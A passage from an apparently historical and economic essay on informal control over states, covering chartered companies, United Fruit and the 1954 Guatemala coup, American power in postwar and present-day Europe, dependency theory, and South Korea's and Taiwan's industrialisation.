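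Average compliance rates hide the cases of governments that have no other source of funds. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms that the European Union and the IMF had offered for more loans. The banks were already shut because the European Central Bank had capped its emergency lending to them, and Greece had missed a payment to the Fund. Eight days after the vote, the government accepted terms at least as harsh. Its ministers plainly did not want them, but thought they could refuse only by leaving the euro. This case meets the working test, and nobody threatened force. But the decisive pressure came from the central bank and the other euro governments, and the Fund put no money into the new programme, which Greece completed in August 2018.

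## Companies that governed territory or controlled governments

Private companies have controlled countries for profit, and some ruled them outright. From the seventeenth century, European rulers gave certain merchant companies charters that let them act as states overseas. A modern multinational has no such charter. It owns property under the host country's laws, and if the government there turns against it, the company has to bargain, sue, bribe or ask its home government for help.

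Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call the chartered companies "company-states". A typical charter gave a company a monopoly on certain trade with a region. It also let the company found colonies, judge civil and criminal cases, mint coins, collect taxes, keep an army and navy, and make war or peace with non-European rulers. The company's shareholders still expected a profit. By the late eighteenth century, the Dutch East India Company's governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

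### Why rulers gave these powers away

Phillips and Sharman argue that European rulers chartered companies because they wanted overseas empires but couldn't pay for them. Spain and Portugal had shown how much such an empire could earn, but other governments could barely tax their own subjects. Granting a monopoly cost a ruler little and gave investors a reason to take the risk.

The investors gained by supplying their own protection. Unarmed merchants had to pay local rulers or hired guards, while a company with warships could defend its cargoes and attack its competitors. The company also kept its capital from one voyage to the next. Earlier merchants had usually pooled money for a single expedition, so one lost ship could end the business.

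Distance made the companies' agents as hard to supervise as a client government. The English East India Company let its employees buy shares and trade on their own account. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now Canada, paid bonuses, searched ships and opened private letters. Portugal ran its Asian trade through royal officials who served for three years and had no stake in the profits, and many stole what they could. The French, Danish and Portuguese kings tried to copy the companies but would not give up control. French kings broke so many promises to investors that they resorted to letting nobles pay fines by buying company shares.

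Phillips and Sharman credit the companies' design for their success against Portugal. The Dutch also had more ships and money than the Portuguese, so the design was probably only part of the reason. In India, the private trading that kept English employees loyal also helped draw their employer into a war.

### The East India Company in Bengal

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600. For about 150 years it traded in India by permission of the Mughal emperors, whose armies it could not have defeated. As the Mughal empire broke up and Britain went to war with France, the Company began to recruit more soldiers.

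In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and made a secret agreement with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's roughly 3,000 men defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, most of whom did not fight. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

For the next eight years Bengal's government was a client of the Company. When Mir Jafar fell behind with his payments in 1760, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. The Company's employees claimed exemption from Bengal's customs duties for their private trade, which cost the new nawab revenue and ruined Indian merchants who had to pay. In 1763 he abolished the duties for everyone, and the Company went to war with him. This fits Robinson's theory of collaboration, because the foreigners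 demanded so much from their partner that he could not meet his obligations at home. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000 opponents, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

Clive sent the directors an optimistic forecast for the first year, in which he still expected to spend about half the revenue on holding the province. He expected to collect 25 million rupees. Civil and military expenses would take 6 million, the nawab's allowance 4.2 million and the emperor's tribute 2.6 million, leaving 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million.

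The surplus soon shrank. Military costs rose, the Company fought an expensive war with Mysore, and a famine in 1769–70 killed millions of Bengalis. Shareholders had pushed the dividend up to 12.5%, and from 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year. In 1772, seven years after it began collecting Bengal's taxes, the Company could not pay its bills. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, limited its dividends and created a governor-general with a council to supervise its Indian territories.

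The East India Company took over Bengal with very few people. The historian William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), counts about 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers there in 1765, when the Company was granted the right to collect the province's taxes. If Bengal had 30 million inhabitants, a rough contemporary figure, that is 0.7 soldiers per 1,000, a third of the ratio in occupied Germany after 1945. The Company could manage with so few because it left the nawab's officials to collect the taxes until 1772.

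The East India Company's armies grew as it conquered more territory. The National Army Museum puts them at 250,000 men by the early nineteenth century, most of them Indian soldiers under British officers. NIOS, India's open-school board, gives about 200,000 for 1824. Britain's army was about as large at the height of the war against Napoleon, but had only around 100,000 men in the 1820s. Cartwright notes in *The Armies of the East India Company* that land taxes and trade paid for the Company's troops and a navy.

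The Company also used a cheaper method, the subsidiary alliance. An Indian prince kept his throne and his internal administration, but he paid for Company troops stationed in his state and let the Company control his foreign relations. This was informal empire, but it was not always stable, because a prince who could not pay might have to hand over land instead. The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, gave up about half his territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856. Anger at the annexation contributed to the revolt of 1857.

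By then the Company was in effect a government department. A board of ministers had supervised its Indian policy since 1784. Parliament ended its monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, after which shareholders drew their dividends from Indian taxes. In 1858 the Crown took over its territories and armies.

### Why chartered companies disappeared

Phillips and Sharman argue that these companies could make money from ports and sea routes but not from governing large populations. From the mid-eighteenth century, European wars spread to Asia and the Indian states that had sheltered the companies collapsed, so the companies needed bigger armies and taxed more people to pay for them. The Dutch East India Company spent more on its territories than it earned from trade for most of the century, and was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European states learned to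 govern such territories themselves, using salaried officials chosen by examination. Navies suppressed piracy, so merchants no longer needed their own warships. The Independent Institute, reviewing the book that grew out of this work, stresses another cause of the companies' decline, a system of international law that left no room for their private arrangements with local rulers.

Until 1870, the Hudson's Bay Company governed a vast, thinly populated area that was hard for rivals to reach. It gave up the territory when officials in London and Canada doubted that it could keep the Americans out.

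In the 1880s several European governments tried company rule again, some copying early charters word for word. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British East Africa Company folded within a few years, and the British South Africa Company lasted longer but lost money. Phillips and Sharman see this as evidence that the conditions for company rule no longer existed. But many of these territories had little trade to tax, so a company might have lost money there in earlier centuries too.

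### United Fruit in Central America

The United Fruit Company of Boston had no charter from the United States government and no right to tax or make war. Its position in Central America grew out of an 1884 agreement in which Costa Rica granted the American contractor Minor Keith a large area of undeveloped land in return for finishing a railway to the Caribbean coast. Keith planted bananas along the track to feed his workers and then exported them. United Fruit took over the business when it formed in 1899.

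*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) reports that the United Fruit Company owned 1.33 million hectares in Latin America by 1930. In Costa Rica it owned about 459,000 hectares, roughly 9% of the country. It employed about 7% of the country's workers on average and accounted for 58% of exports in 1950. In Guatemala it owned over 200,000 hectares, most of it uncultivated, and employed more than 10,000 people. It was also the largest shareholder in the railway company that owned nearly all of Guatemala's track and the pier at its main Atlantic port.

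A fruit company could sometimes change a government by itself. In 1910–11 Samuel Zemurray, who ran a smaller banana company in Honduras, feared that a planned American loan and customs receivership would end his tax exemptions. He paid for a ship, weapons and mercenaries for an exiled former president, Manuel Bonilla, who regained power and gave Zemurray land and the exemptions. United Fruit bought Zemurray's company in 1929, and he later ran United Fruit. After Honduras taxed banana exports in 1974, the company, by then called United Brands, bribed a Honduran official with $1.25 million, and the government halved the tax. The company had not threatened Honduras with more harm than it could bear, so under the working test this was closer to a purchase than to control. The president lost office in 1975 when the bribe became public.

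Costa Rica could refuse the company on some points. In 1904 it settled a dispute over the edge of the concession by declaring some of the land state property and forbidding its sale to the company. The new boundary followed a river except where that would have split existing plots. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten use these exceptions to compare households on either side of the boundary, on land that was otherwise alike. In 1973, households inside the former concession were 29% less likely to be poor. By 2011 just over half of the gap had closed. UCLA Economics' *Multinationals, Monopsony and the United Fruit Company*, a summary of another version of the study, gives 26%. The published paper, by Méndez and Van Patten (2022), also finds a lasting benefit.

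They attribute it to hospitals, schools and roads. In some cases the company spent twice as much per pupil or patient as the government did. Workers who disliked the plantations could earn good wages in the coffee harvest, and in reports from the 1920s the company complained that labourers kept leaving. One report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for families to keep them. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten built a model of the economy in which the company raised Costa Rican welfare by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by 6% if workers had been half as mobile.

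The study compares plantation land with neighbouring land that had no plantation. It doesn't show how the same land would have developed under a Costa Rican owner, or how the company's influence affected Costa Rican politics. The result for living standards may not apply to Guatemala, where workers may have had fewer alternatives.

### Who wanted the 1954 coup in Guatemala

In June 1952 Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, signed a land reform that took idle land from large estates and paid for it in bonds, at the value the owners had declared for tax. United Fruit had declared a low value, so when the government took about 95,000 hectares from the company in 1953, it offered roughly $0.6 million. The US State Department demanded $15.9 million. The CIA armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas and supported them with aircraft, and in June 1954 they invaded from Honduras.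 Guatemalan officers feared that the United States would invade if they defeated the exiles, and would not fight for Árbenz. He resigned on 27 June, and Castillo Armas returned the land.

Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), emphasise the company's part. It hired the publicist Edward Bernays, who took American journalists on tours of Guatemala, and it had connections in government. Among them, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu list Allen Dulles, the CIA director and a former member of the company's board, and John Moore Cabot, the State Department official for Latin America, whose brother had run the company.

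In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) looked for signs that investors knew of secret operations by the CIA or its allies against governments that had seized foreign companies' property. They studied Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile, using declassified documents to date 22 secret decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. They then measured how far the companies' shares moved beyond what the wider market would predict. Shares in a company that had lost all its assets would have gained about 9% in the four days after an approval. Shares also moved on plans that governments later cancelled and never announced. The effect vanished when the researchers shifted the dates by between 5 and 40 days. Cuba was an exception, perhaps because the plans were an open secret.

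Dube and colleagues estimate that United Fruit's seized Guatemalan property came to 14.8% of its market value, so each approval raised its shares by about 2.4%, or some $13 million. They value that property at $78 million, far more than the State Department's claim, but a lower figure would not change the rise in the shares. The Guatemalan result rests on only four decisions, and after ten days it is no longer statistically significant. Someone was evidently trading on secrets, and the company stood to gain, but Dube and colleagues say they cannot tell who was trading, or whether profits mattered more to American officials than ideology did.

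Piero Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* (1991) gives more weight to anti-communism. He found that Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, who helped design the land reform. Their leader, José Manuel Fortuny, told Gleijeses that the Americans would have overthrown them even if Guatemala had grown no bananas. The CIA approved its first plan against Árbenz in August 1952, before the government had taken any of United Fruit's land. Five days after he resigned, the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade. When Bolivia's revolutionary government nationalised the country's largest tin mines in 1952, Washington sent aid because it regarded the leaders as a barrier to communism.

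This evidence makes it unlikely that the United States acted only to recover a company's land, but it does not show that the company was irrelevant. The land reform was already law by August 1952, and United Fruit agreed to carry weapons for the first plan on its own ships. Officials looking for communists also treated the seizure of American property as a sign of communist influence. Anti-communism was probably reason enough for the coup, and the company helped persuade Washington that communism was a threat in Guatemala.

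United Fruit got its land back only because the United States had used force. The US government also sued the company, and the case ended in 1958 with an order to give up part of its banana business. In 1972 the company sold its Guatemalan plantations to Del Monte, another American company. Guatemala had a civil war from 1960 to 1996, in which about 200,000 people died or disappeared.

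## American power in postwar Western Europe by invitation

When the United States helped bring down Guatemala's government in 1954, it also had several hundred thousand troops in Western Europe at the request of governments there. The Norwegian historian Lundestad argued in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) that American influence grew more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the Second World War, and that Western European governments often pressed for this growth. His evidence came from the requests they made up to 1952.

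Britain negotiated an American loan of $3.75 billion in 1945. In February 1947 it told Washington that it could no longer afford to support the Greek and Turkish governments, and the United States took over that support. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, then worked for a military alliance with the Americans. France borrowed $650 million from the United States in 1946. In March 1948, days after communists took power in Prague, the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, also asked Washington for a military alliance.

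Norway had hoped to stay on good terms with both the Soviet Union and the West, but that same month its foreign minister, Halvard Lange, feared that Moscow would demand a treaty like the one it was pressing on Finland. He asked the British and Americans what help Norway could expect. Norway joined NATO, the American-led alliance, in 1949, but refused to allow foreign bases on its soil in peacetime.

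West Germany is the weakest of the four cases, because American, British and French troops occupied it and it did not become sovereign until 1955. Still, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer asked for more Allied troops in August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and offered to contribute German troops.

The United States had its own reasons to be in Europe, chiefly fear of the Soviet Union, so the invitations cannot be the whole explanation. But the number of American soldiers there fell from about three million when Germany surrendered to well under 200,000 in early 1950, before passing 400,000 later in the decade. The invitations came from governments, which did not speak for all their citizens. In France, for example, Communists won more than a quarter of the vote in 1946.

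### What "empire" means when governments consent

Lundestad used "empire" for a hierarchy in which one state is much stronger than the others. Countries can belong to such a hierarchy willingly, but the definition does not specify how much the strongest state controls. The historians Dobson and Marsh doubt that the United States controlled much in Western Europe. They write that after 1950 American officials could not topple inconvenient leaders there, build client states or settle matters with aid.

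Norway wanted to join NATO, so its membership does not count as American control under the working test applied to Argentina. A case in which an ally disagreed with the United States and gave way might count.

The American political scientist John Ikenberry argued that after a major war, weaker states fear that the strongest one will either dominate or abandon them. The strongest state can calm both fears by tying itself to rules and institutions that limit how it uses its strength, and in return the others accept its leadership without being forced. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he used this argument to explain why America's alliances outlasted the Soviet threat, which many theorists had not expected. *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter from his later book *Liberal Leviathan*, describes security and open markets as "services"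 that the United States provided.

Lundestad's and Ikenberry's arguments are compatible, since governments are more likely to invite a power they expect to restrain itself. But nobody could compel the United States to keep to the rules. In 1971 Richard Nixon did not consult his allies before he stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold.

### The Marshall Plan

The Marshall Plan was the largest thing the Europeans asked for. It transferred $12.5 billion to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951 (Crafts 2011, *The Marshall Plan*), a little over 1% of American output a year and about 2% of the recipients' output.

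| Recipient | Aid, 1948–51 | Share of recipient's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $2,826 million | 1.8% |
| France | $2,445 million | 2.2% |
| Italy | $1,316 million | 2.3% |
| West Germany | $1,297 million | 1.5% |
| Netherlands | $877 million | 4.0% |
| Austria | $561 million | 5.7% |
| Norway | $237 million | 2.5% |
| Sweden | $119 million | 0.4% |

Most of the aid came as goods, with food the largest category. Each government paid the value of what it received, in its own currency, into a "counterpart fund", and needed the American aid agency's approval to spend the money. Each government also signed a treaty promising stable public finances and freer trade, including trade with West Germany.

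The British economic historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the aid had only a small effect on growth and that Europe was already recovering. In his view Europe was short of dollars in 1947 largely because it was importing so much for an investment boom. Growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of capital, labour and productivity, supports him on the money. Suppose all the aid went into investment, raising it by 2% of output. With a capital stock worth about twice a year's output, capital would grow one percentage point faster. Economists usually assume that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, so

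extra growth = 0.35 × (2 ÷ 2) = 0.35 percentage points a year

Much of the Marshall Plan aid went on things other than investment, which should have reduced its effect on growth. But in a 1992 statistical study, Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan found that each dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents and that this investment was unusually productive. They estimated that the aid raised growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, adding roughly 1% to output by the end of the plan.

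In 1993 Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen accepted that the direct effect of Marshall aid was small but argued that the conditions attached to it mattered more. Aid made it less painful to balance budgets and stop inflation, and the treaties pushed governments towards markets and trade. Their best evidence is the European Payments Union of 1950, which the United States supported with $350 million. Before then, a country could not use what it earned from one neighbour to pay another, so each pair of countries had to balance its trade. The union let each member settle its overall balance with the group instead, and by 1958 trade among members was 2.3 times its 1950 level.

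Crafts thinks the Marshall Plan's indirect effects were probably larger than its direct ones, but that most countries could have freed their trade a few years later without it. Spain, which was left out of the plan, freed its trade in 1959. Crafts's reading seems the fairest, though it means nobody can say how much difference the plan's conditions made.

Milward also claimed that the United States could not remake Europe to its own design, and the evidence supports him. American planners wanted a customs union and freely convertible currencies, but after bargaining with Britain and France they got the payments union. Britain used 97% of its counterpart money to reduce its national debt and went on nationalising industries. In France and Italy, American officials wanted moderate governments to survive, so they had to release the funds and could not use them to change policy. South Vietnam's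 leaders later had the same kind of leverage over Washington.

The clearest case of coercion involved the Netherlands, which was fighting to keep Indonesia. In December 1948 the United States suspended Marshall aid to the Dutch administration there, and members of Congress threatened to cut off the rest. The Dutch gave up Indonesia a year later. Aid was only part of the reason, since they also faced pressure from the United Nations and a guerrilla war they were not winning. But they would hardly have left so soon by choice.

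### Italy, France and Hungary

Before Italy's election of April 1948, the CIA secretly paid the Christian Democrats and other centre parties. A Senate inquiry in the 1970s put the sum at about $1 million, and other estimates are much higher. Marshall warned publicly that aid would stop if the communists won. The Christian Democrats raised their share of the vote from 35% to 48.5%, and the communists and their socialist allies got 31%. The coup in Prague and the Catholic Church's campaigning also helped the Christian Democrats, and Moscow was funding their opponents, so the effect of the American money is unknown.

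Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi wanted this help, so his government was not under American control. The pressure fell on voters, who had to weigh what they might lose by electing the opposition. American troops had left Italy in December 1947, but some officials were ready to bring them back. In March 1948 the diplomat George Kennan suggested that the Italian government ban the Communist Party before the vote. He expected the ban to lead to civil war, which would give the United States grounds to reoccupy air bases at Foggia. His superiors did not take up the idea.

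In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told President Lyndon Johnson that France would leave NATO's military command and that foreign forces must leave French soil. Johnson overruled advisers who wanted a harsher response. American forces had left by April 1967, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Belgium.

De Gaulle risked little by withdrawing France from NATO's integrated military command. France stayed in the alliance and had its own nuclear weapons. It also lay behind West Germany, so the United States could not defend the Germans without also protecting the French. France returned to the command in 2009.

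After a popular uprising in October 1956, Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, promised free elections, and on 1 November he announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Soviet troops attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died, and some 200,000 people fled the country. The new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

The comparison is imperfect because de Gaulle was an anti-communist who remained an ally, whereas Nagy's plans would have ended communist rule and Soviet control in Hungary. A communist victory in Italy would have been a closer parallel, and Kennan's proposal suggests that Washington might not have accepted one as calmly as it accepted de Gaulle's decision. Even so, the United States never used its army against an ally's population in Western Europe, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary.

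### What consent saved and what it cost

Even with European consent, American power required a large military commitment. The United States kept about 250,000 soldiers in West Germany for much of the Cold War, or 4.5 per 1,000 inhabitants, twice the ratio of the US Constabulary that had policed the defeated country.

American soldiers were in West Germany to fight the Soviet army. The West German government kept order itself and did not need them to protect it from its own voters. The Soviet Union still had well over 300,000 soldiers in East Germany in the 1980s, about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. They were there to face NATO too, but Soviet troops had also crushed an East German uprising in 1953. When Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in barracks in 1989, the communist government collapsed within weeks.

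West Germany also paid part of the cost by buying American weapons, from 1961, to offset the dollars that the troops spent there. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard asked Johnson to ease this burden and got almost nothing. His coalition broke up over the budget a month later, and he was out of office by December. American demands had weakened a partner at home, as in Robinson's account of local collaborators. In 1967, during talks on keeping the troops, the president of the West German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold. The promise comes close to passing the working test, since West Germany feared losing the troops more than it wanted the gold.

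The allies refused other American requests. Britain sent no soldiers to Vietnam, although it relied on American help to support the pound, and in the 1973 Middle East war most European allies would not let the United States supply Israel from their territory. The United States had more success on matters close to the alliance itself, such as money and troop costs, than in getting allies to join its wars. It did force Britain to withdraw from Egypt in 1956, but it did so through financial pressure, by withholding dollars.

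### Whether the invitation still stands

In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry admitted that the American order was in crisis but expected it to last. The United States has since put more strain on it. Denmark has allowed American forces to use Greenland under an agreement of 1951, so Washington already had most of what it needed there by invitation. President Trump still wanted the United States to own the island. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, but he dropped the threat within days and Denmark kept Greenland.

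European governments have given way on other things. In June 2025 NATO members agreed, under pressure from Trump, to raise defence and related spending to 5% of output by 2035, though many were also worried about Russia. In July the European Union accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Its trade commissioner said that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. The EU would surely have refused such lopsided terms from a country it did not rely on for protection, so the deal is better evidence of control than anything in the Marshall Plan's treaties.

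European public trust in the United States has fallen sharply. In a May 2026 survey of 19,481 people in 15 countries for the European Council on Foreign Relations, 11% saw the United States as an ally, down from 22% in November 2024, according to SAN's *Why most Europeans no longer view US as an ally*. About half called it a "necessary partner", and a quarter called it a rival or an adversary. That last group is growing, especially in Denmark, France, Spain and Switzerland, according to CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026). The share expecting American help if their country were attacked ranged from 37% in Poland to 12% in Spain, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Undersøgelse* (2026).

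Most Europeans still seem to want to stay in NATO, though. A poll by the think tank GLOBSEC found that 77% of people in the NATO countries it surveyed would vote to stay in, although more than a third of Europeans considered the United States a security threat, as UNN's *Europeans want the creation of their own EU army* (2026) reports. (GLOBSEC also surveyed the United States, so the 77% may include Americans.) In a separate poll, 29% of Europeans favoured replacing NATO with a European bloc and 28% opposed it, according to the Turkish news site Harici. Bevin invited the United States in, but Europeans who now fear it and still want its protection seem to be staying because leaving would be too risky, which gives Washington more room to make demands until Europe can defend itself.

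Some of the mistrust may pass. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026), the report on the May poll, concludes that Europeans want to rely on themselves but do not expect a permanent break with the United States. Majorities in every country polled except Bulgaria thought relations would improve once Trump left office (Cyprus Mail, 2026). German opinion has recovered before. Pew Research Center's *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic* (2026) found that 21% of Germans called relations with the United States good in September 2026, down from 74% in 2024. The share was 18% in 2020, the last full year of Trump's first term, and rose to 71% a year later.

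## Dependency theory and the countries that escaped it

Western European governments relied on American protection, but they ran industrial countries and could refuse many American demands. From the late 1940s, economists and sociologists in Latin America asked whether countries that sold raw materials and bought factory goods could ever reach that position. Their answers are known as dependency theory, but three of the main versions make different predictions. All three have trouble explaining South Korea and Taiwan, which were Japanese colonies until 1945, relied heavily on the United States afterwards, and became rich.

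### Three theories of dependence

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who had run his country's central bank, wrote the founding text of dependency theory for the United Nations. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) dates the English version to May 1950, the same month as a similar article by the economist Hans Singer. Both argued that raw material prices fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures.

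*The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (Prebisch, 1950) argues that because productivity had risen faster in industry than in farming and mining, factory goods should have become cheaper relative to wheat or copper. Countries that sold wheat and copper would then have shared in industrial progress without building factories. In the paper's example, output per worker rises by 20% in raw materials and 60% in industry. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups of producers can buy 40% more finished goods. If instead incomes rise by 20% in raw materials and 80% in industry, raw-material producers can buy only 12% more and industrial producers 68% more.

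Prebisch thought booms and slumps caused incomes in industrial countries and raw-material producers to diverge. In a boom, industrial employers compete for workers and unions win higher wages. In the slump that follows, those wages hardly fall, so the pressure to cut costs moves to the raw-material producers, whose workers are badly organised. Raw-material prices rise relative to factory prices in the boom, then fall by more than that in the slump. The theory would be wrong if the relative price of raw materials did not fall, or if it fell only because productivity grew faster in farms and mines than in factories. It also implies that raw-material producers could escape by industrialising. Prebisch did not recommend cutting off trade, and wrote that "the solution does not lie in growth at the expense of foreign trade".

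Later writers took over Prebisch's vocabulary but changed the theory a good deal, as *Raul Prebisch and the origins of the doctrine of unequal exchange* points out. The most radical of them was Andre Gunder Frank, an economist who trained at Chicago and moved to Chile. Antunes de Oliveira, in *A Radical Invitation for Latin America*, counts Frank's 1966 article, *The Development of Underdevelopment*, among the founding texts of dependency theory. In it, Frank argued that the rich countries had once been undeveloped but never underdeveloped. He held that trade with the rich centre had created underdevelopment in its "satellites" by draining away their surplus.

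Frank therefore predicted that satellites would grow most when their ties to the centre were weakest, as he thought Latin America had during the world wars and the Depression. He also predicted that the regions with the closest past ties would now be the poorest. A poor country that industrialised while its ties to the centre were closest would refute him.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist who later became president, and the Chilean Enzo Faletto disagreed with Frank in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969). They thought dependent countries could grow and even industrialise, but expected foreign companies to own the advanced industries, technology to come from abroad and factories to serve a small group of well-off consumers. The American sociologist Peter Evans described Brazil this way in *Dependent Development* (1979) and traced its growth to an alliance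 of multinationals, local capitalists and the state.

To refute this version, a country would have to start out dependent and end up with its own firms, its own technology and widely shared incomes. Growth alone would not be enough. Cardoso objected to attempts to turn the theory into a set of measurements, which makes it harder to tell when the evidence counts against it.

### Raw-material prices since 1650

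Prebisch used British trade prices, which showed that raw materials that had bought 100 units of manufactures in 1876–80 bought 64 in 1936–38, a fall of about 0.75% a year. The series has serious problems. British import prices included freight, and shipping became much cheaper, so a ton of wheat could cost less in Liverpool without earning the farmer in Argentina any less. The series also did not account for improvements in the quality of factory goods, as Prebisch admitted, and its final years fell during a depression.

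Economists have since built better price series. In 1988 Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang of the World Bank compared the prices of 24 commodities with those of manufactures from 1900 to 1986. They found a relative decline of about 0.5% a year, or 0.6% without fuels. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), Harvey, Kellard and colleagues traced the relative prices of 25 commodities back to the seventeenth century and found a significant downward trend in 11 of them over all or part of the period. Harvey and colleagues later found that a combined index had declined over the whole industrial age, and faster since the 1870s. An early version of that study divides the years from 1650 to 2010 into four periods, and the decline mostly steepens from one to the next.

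Other methods support the Prebisch-Singer thesis less. *The Long-Run Behaviour of the Terms of Trade* finds mixed evidence in 24 commodity prices from 1900 to 2010, with an abrupt change in every series. *Unit roots, flexible trends and the Prebisch-Singer hypothesis* (Winkelried, 2015) allows for long swings in prices and finds relatively limited support. The strongest evidence against the thesis comes from *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024), which finds that the real prices of 42 commodities rose by 0.28% a year between 1900 and 2023, by 0.53% a year from 1950 and by 0.31% a year from 1975.

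These results conflict less than they seem to. Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, so oil counts heavily, while Harvey and colleagues' count of 11 series gives tea and oil equal weight. Over the long run, fuels and minerals have tended to gain value and crops to lose it. Jacks also measures commodity prices against consumer prices, which include services. Services have generally risen in price faster than manufactured goods, so a comparison with manufactured goods alone would probably make raw materials look even better.

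The price decline is therefore real for many crops but is not a general law. It is also too small to explain why countries stay poor. A country whose export prices fell by 0.6% a year could make up the loss by exporting 0.6% more each year. By comparison, Korean income per head grew by more than 6% a year for three decades. A falling price also does not show that anyone controls the exporting country. Frank and Cardoso and Faletto make that part of the argument, holding that the foreign connection shapes what a government wants, as critics say it did in Argentina.

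### How South Korea and Taiwan industrialised

In 1960 South Korea and Taiwan had about a tenth of American income per head, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures. South Korea's exports were mostly ores, fish, raw silk and other primary goods. By 2010 both countries had about two thirds of American income per head or more. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) and Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) are the best-known accounts of how the two governments achieved this growth.

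Land reform came first and removed the class most likely to resist. American occupation authorities in Korea sold off Japanese-owned farmland in 1948, and a 1950 law limited holdings to about three hectares. Taiwan's government capped rents in 1949 and in 1953 made landlords sell most of their land to tenants, partly in exchange for shares in state companies. The government had just arrived from mainland China and owed Taiwanese landlords nothing. These reforms left neither country with powerful landowners who lived off exports, like those who dominated Argentina.

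The state also controlled credit. After Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, he nationalised South Korea's commercial banks, so a company that wanted cheap loans had to satisfy the government. Amsden stressed that the government wanted something in return, usually exports. A firm can deceive an official about its efficiency more easily than it can persuade foreign customers to buy bad products, so the government could use export sales to judge which firms deserved more help. Firms that did badly could lose their credit. When Shinjin, once the largest Korean car maker, failed in the 1970s, state-controlled banks passed its stake to Daewoo.

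Taiwan relied more on state-owned companies for steel and petrochemicals and on small private firms for exports. Wade describes how officials restricted imports of a product while local producers learned to make it, but expected the producers' prices to approach world prices. If they did not, buyers could get permission to import. Many Latin American governments also protected their industries, but they seldom threatened to withdraw that protection.

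### What the heavy-industry drive achieved

Until January 1973, South Korea gave nearly the same export incentives to all industries. Park's government then began to favour six sectors, including steel, shipbuilding, electronics and petrochemicals. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, traces the decision to fear of having to face the North without an arms industry, after Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies would have to provide more of their own defence. Foreign lenders had refused to help with earlier plans. The World Bank blocked a steel mill in 1969 because Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government built the mill anyway, partly with money Japan had paid when the two countries restored relations in 1965.

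Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, with interest rates about five percentage points lower than on ordinary loans. Targeted industries also got tax breaks and could import machinery and materials with little or no duty. The policy ended after Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979.

Lane compared targeted and untargeted industries each year from before the drive until 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates until 1972, which makes it more plausible that the later gap came from the policy. He used two datasets, one with narrow industry categories and one with broad ones. He reports most results as logarithms, and the percentages below use his conversion method.

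| Targeted industries relative to others after 1973 | Narrow categories | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% (not significant) |
| Output per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Investment | +81% | +25% (not significant) |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The targeted industries stayed ahead in output after the subsidies ended, and their advantage in exports kept growing. By 1983 heavy and chemical goods had passed the government's target of half of manufactured exports. Comparisons with similar countries give similar results. Lane also found faster growth in industries that bought a lot from the targeted ones, though prices in those buying industries had already begun to fall before 1973. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little.

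This evidence is better than that of earlier studies, several of which found that protection and subsidies were associated with poor performance. But the productivity gains were much smaller than the output gains. In the 1980s, plants in targeted industries were between 0% and 6% more productive than others by a measure that accounts for both capital and labour. Lane acknowledges that he did not calculate what the drive cost or whether the country as a whole gained. Investment in other industries did not fall, but the same credit might have done more there. By 1980 South Korea had heavy foreign debts, high inflation and a shrinking economy.

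### American help and open markets

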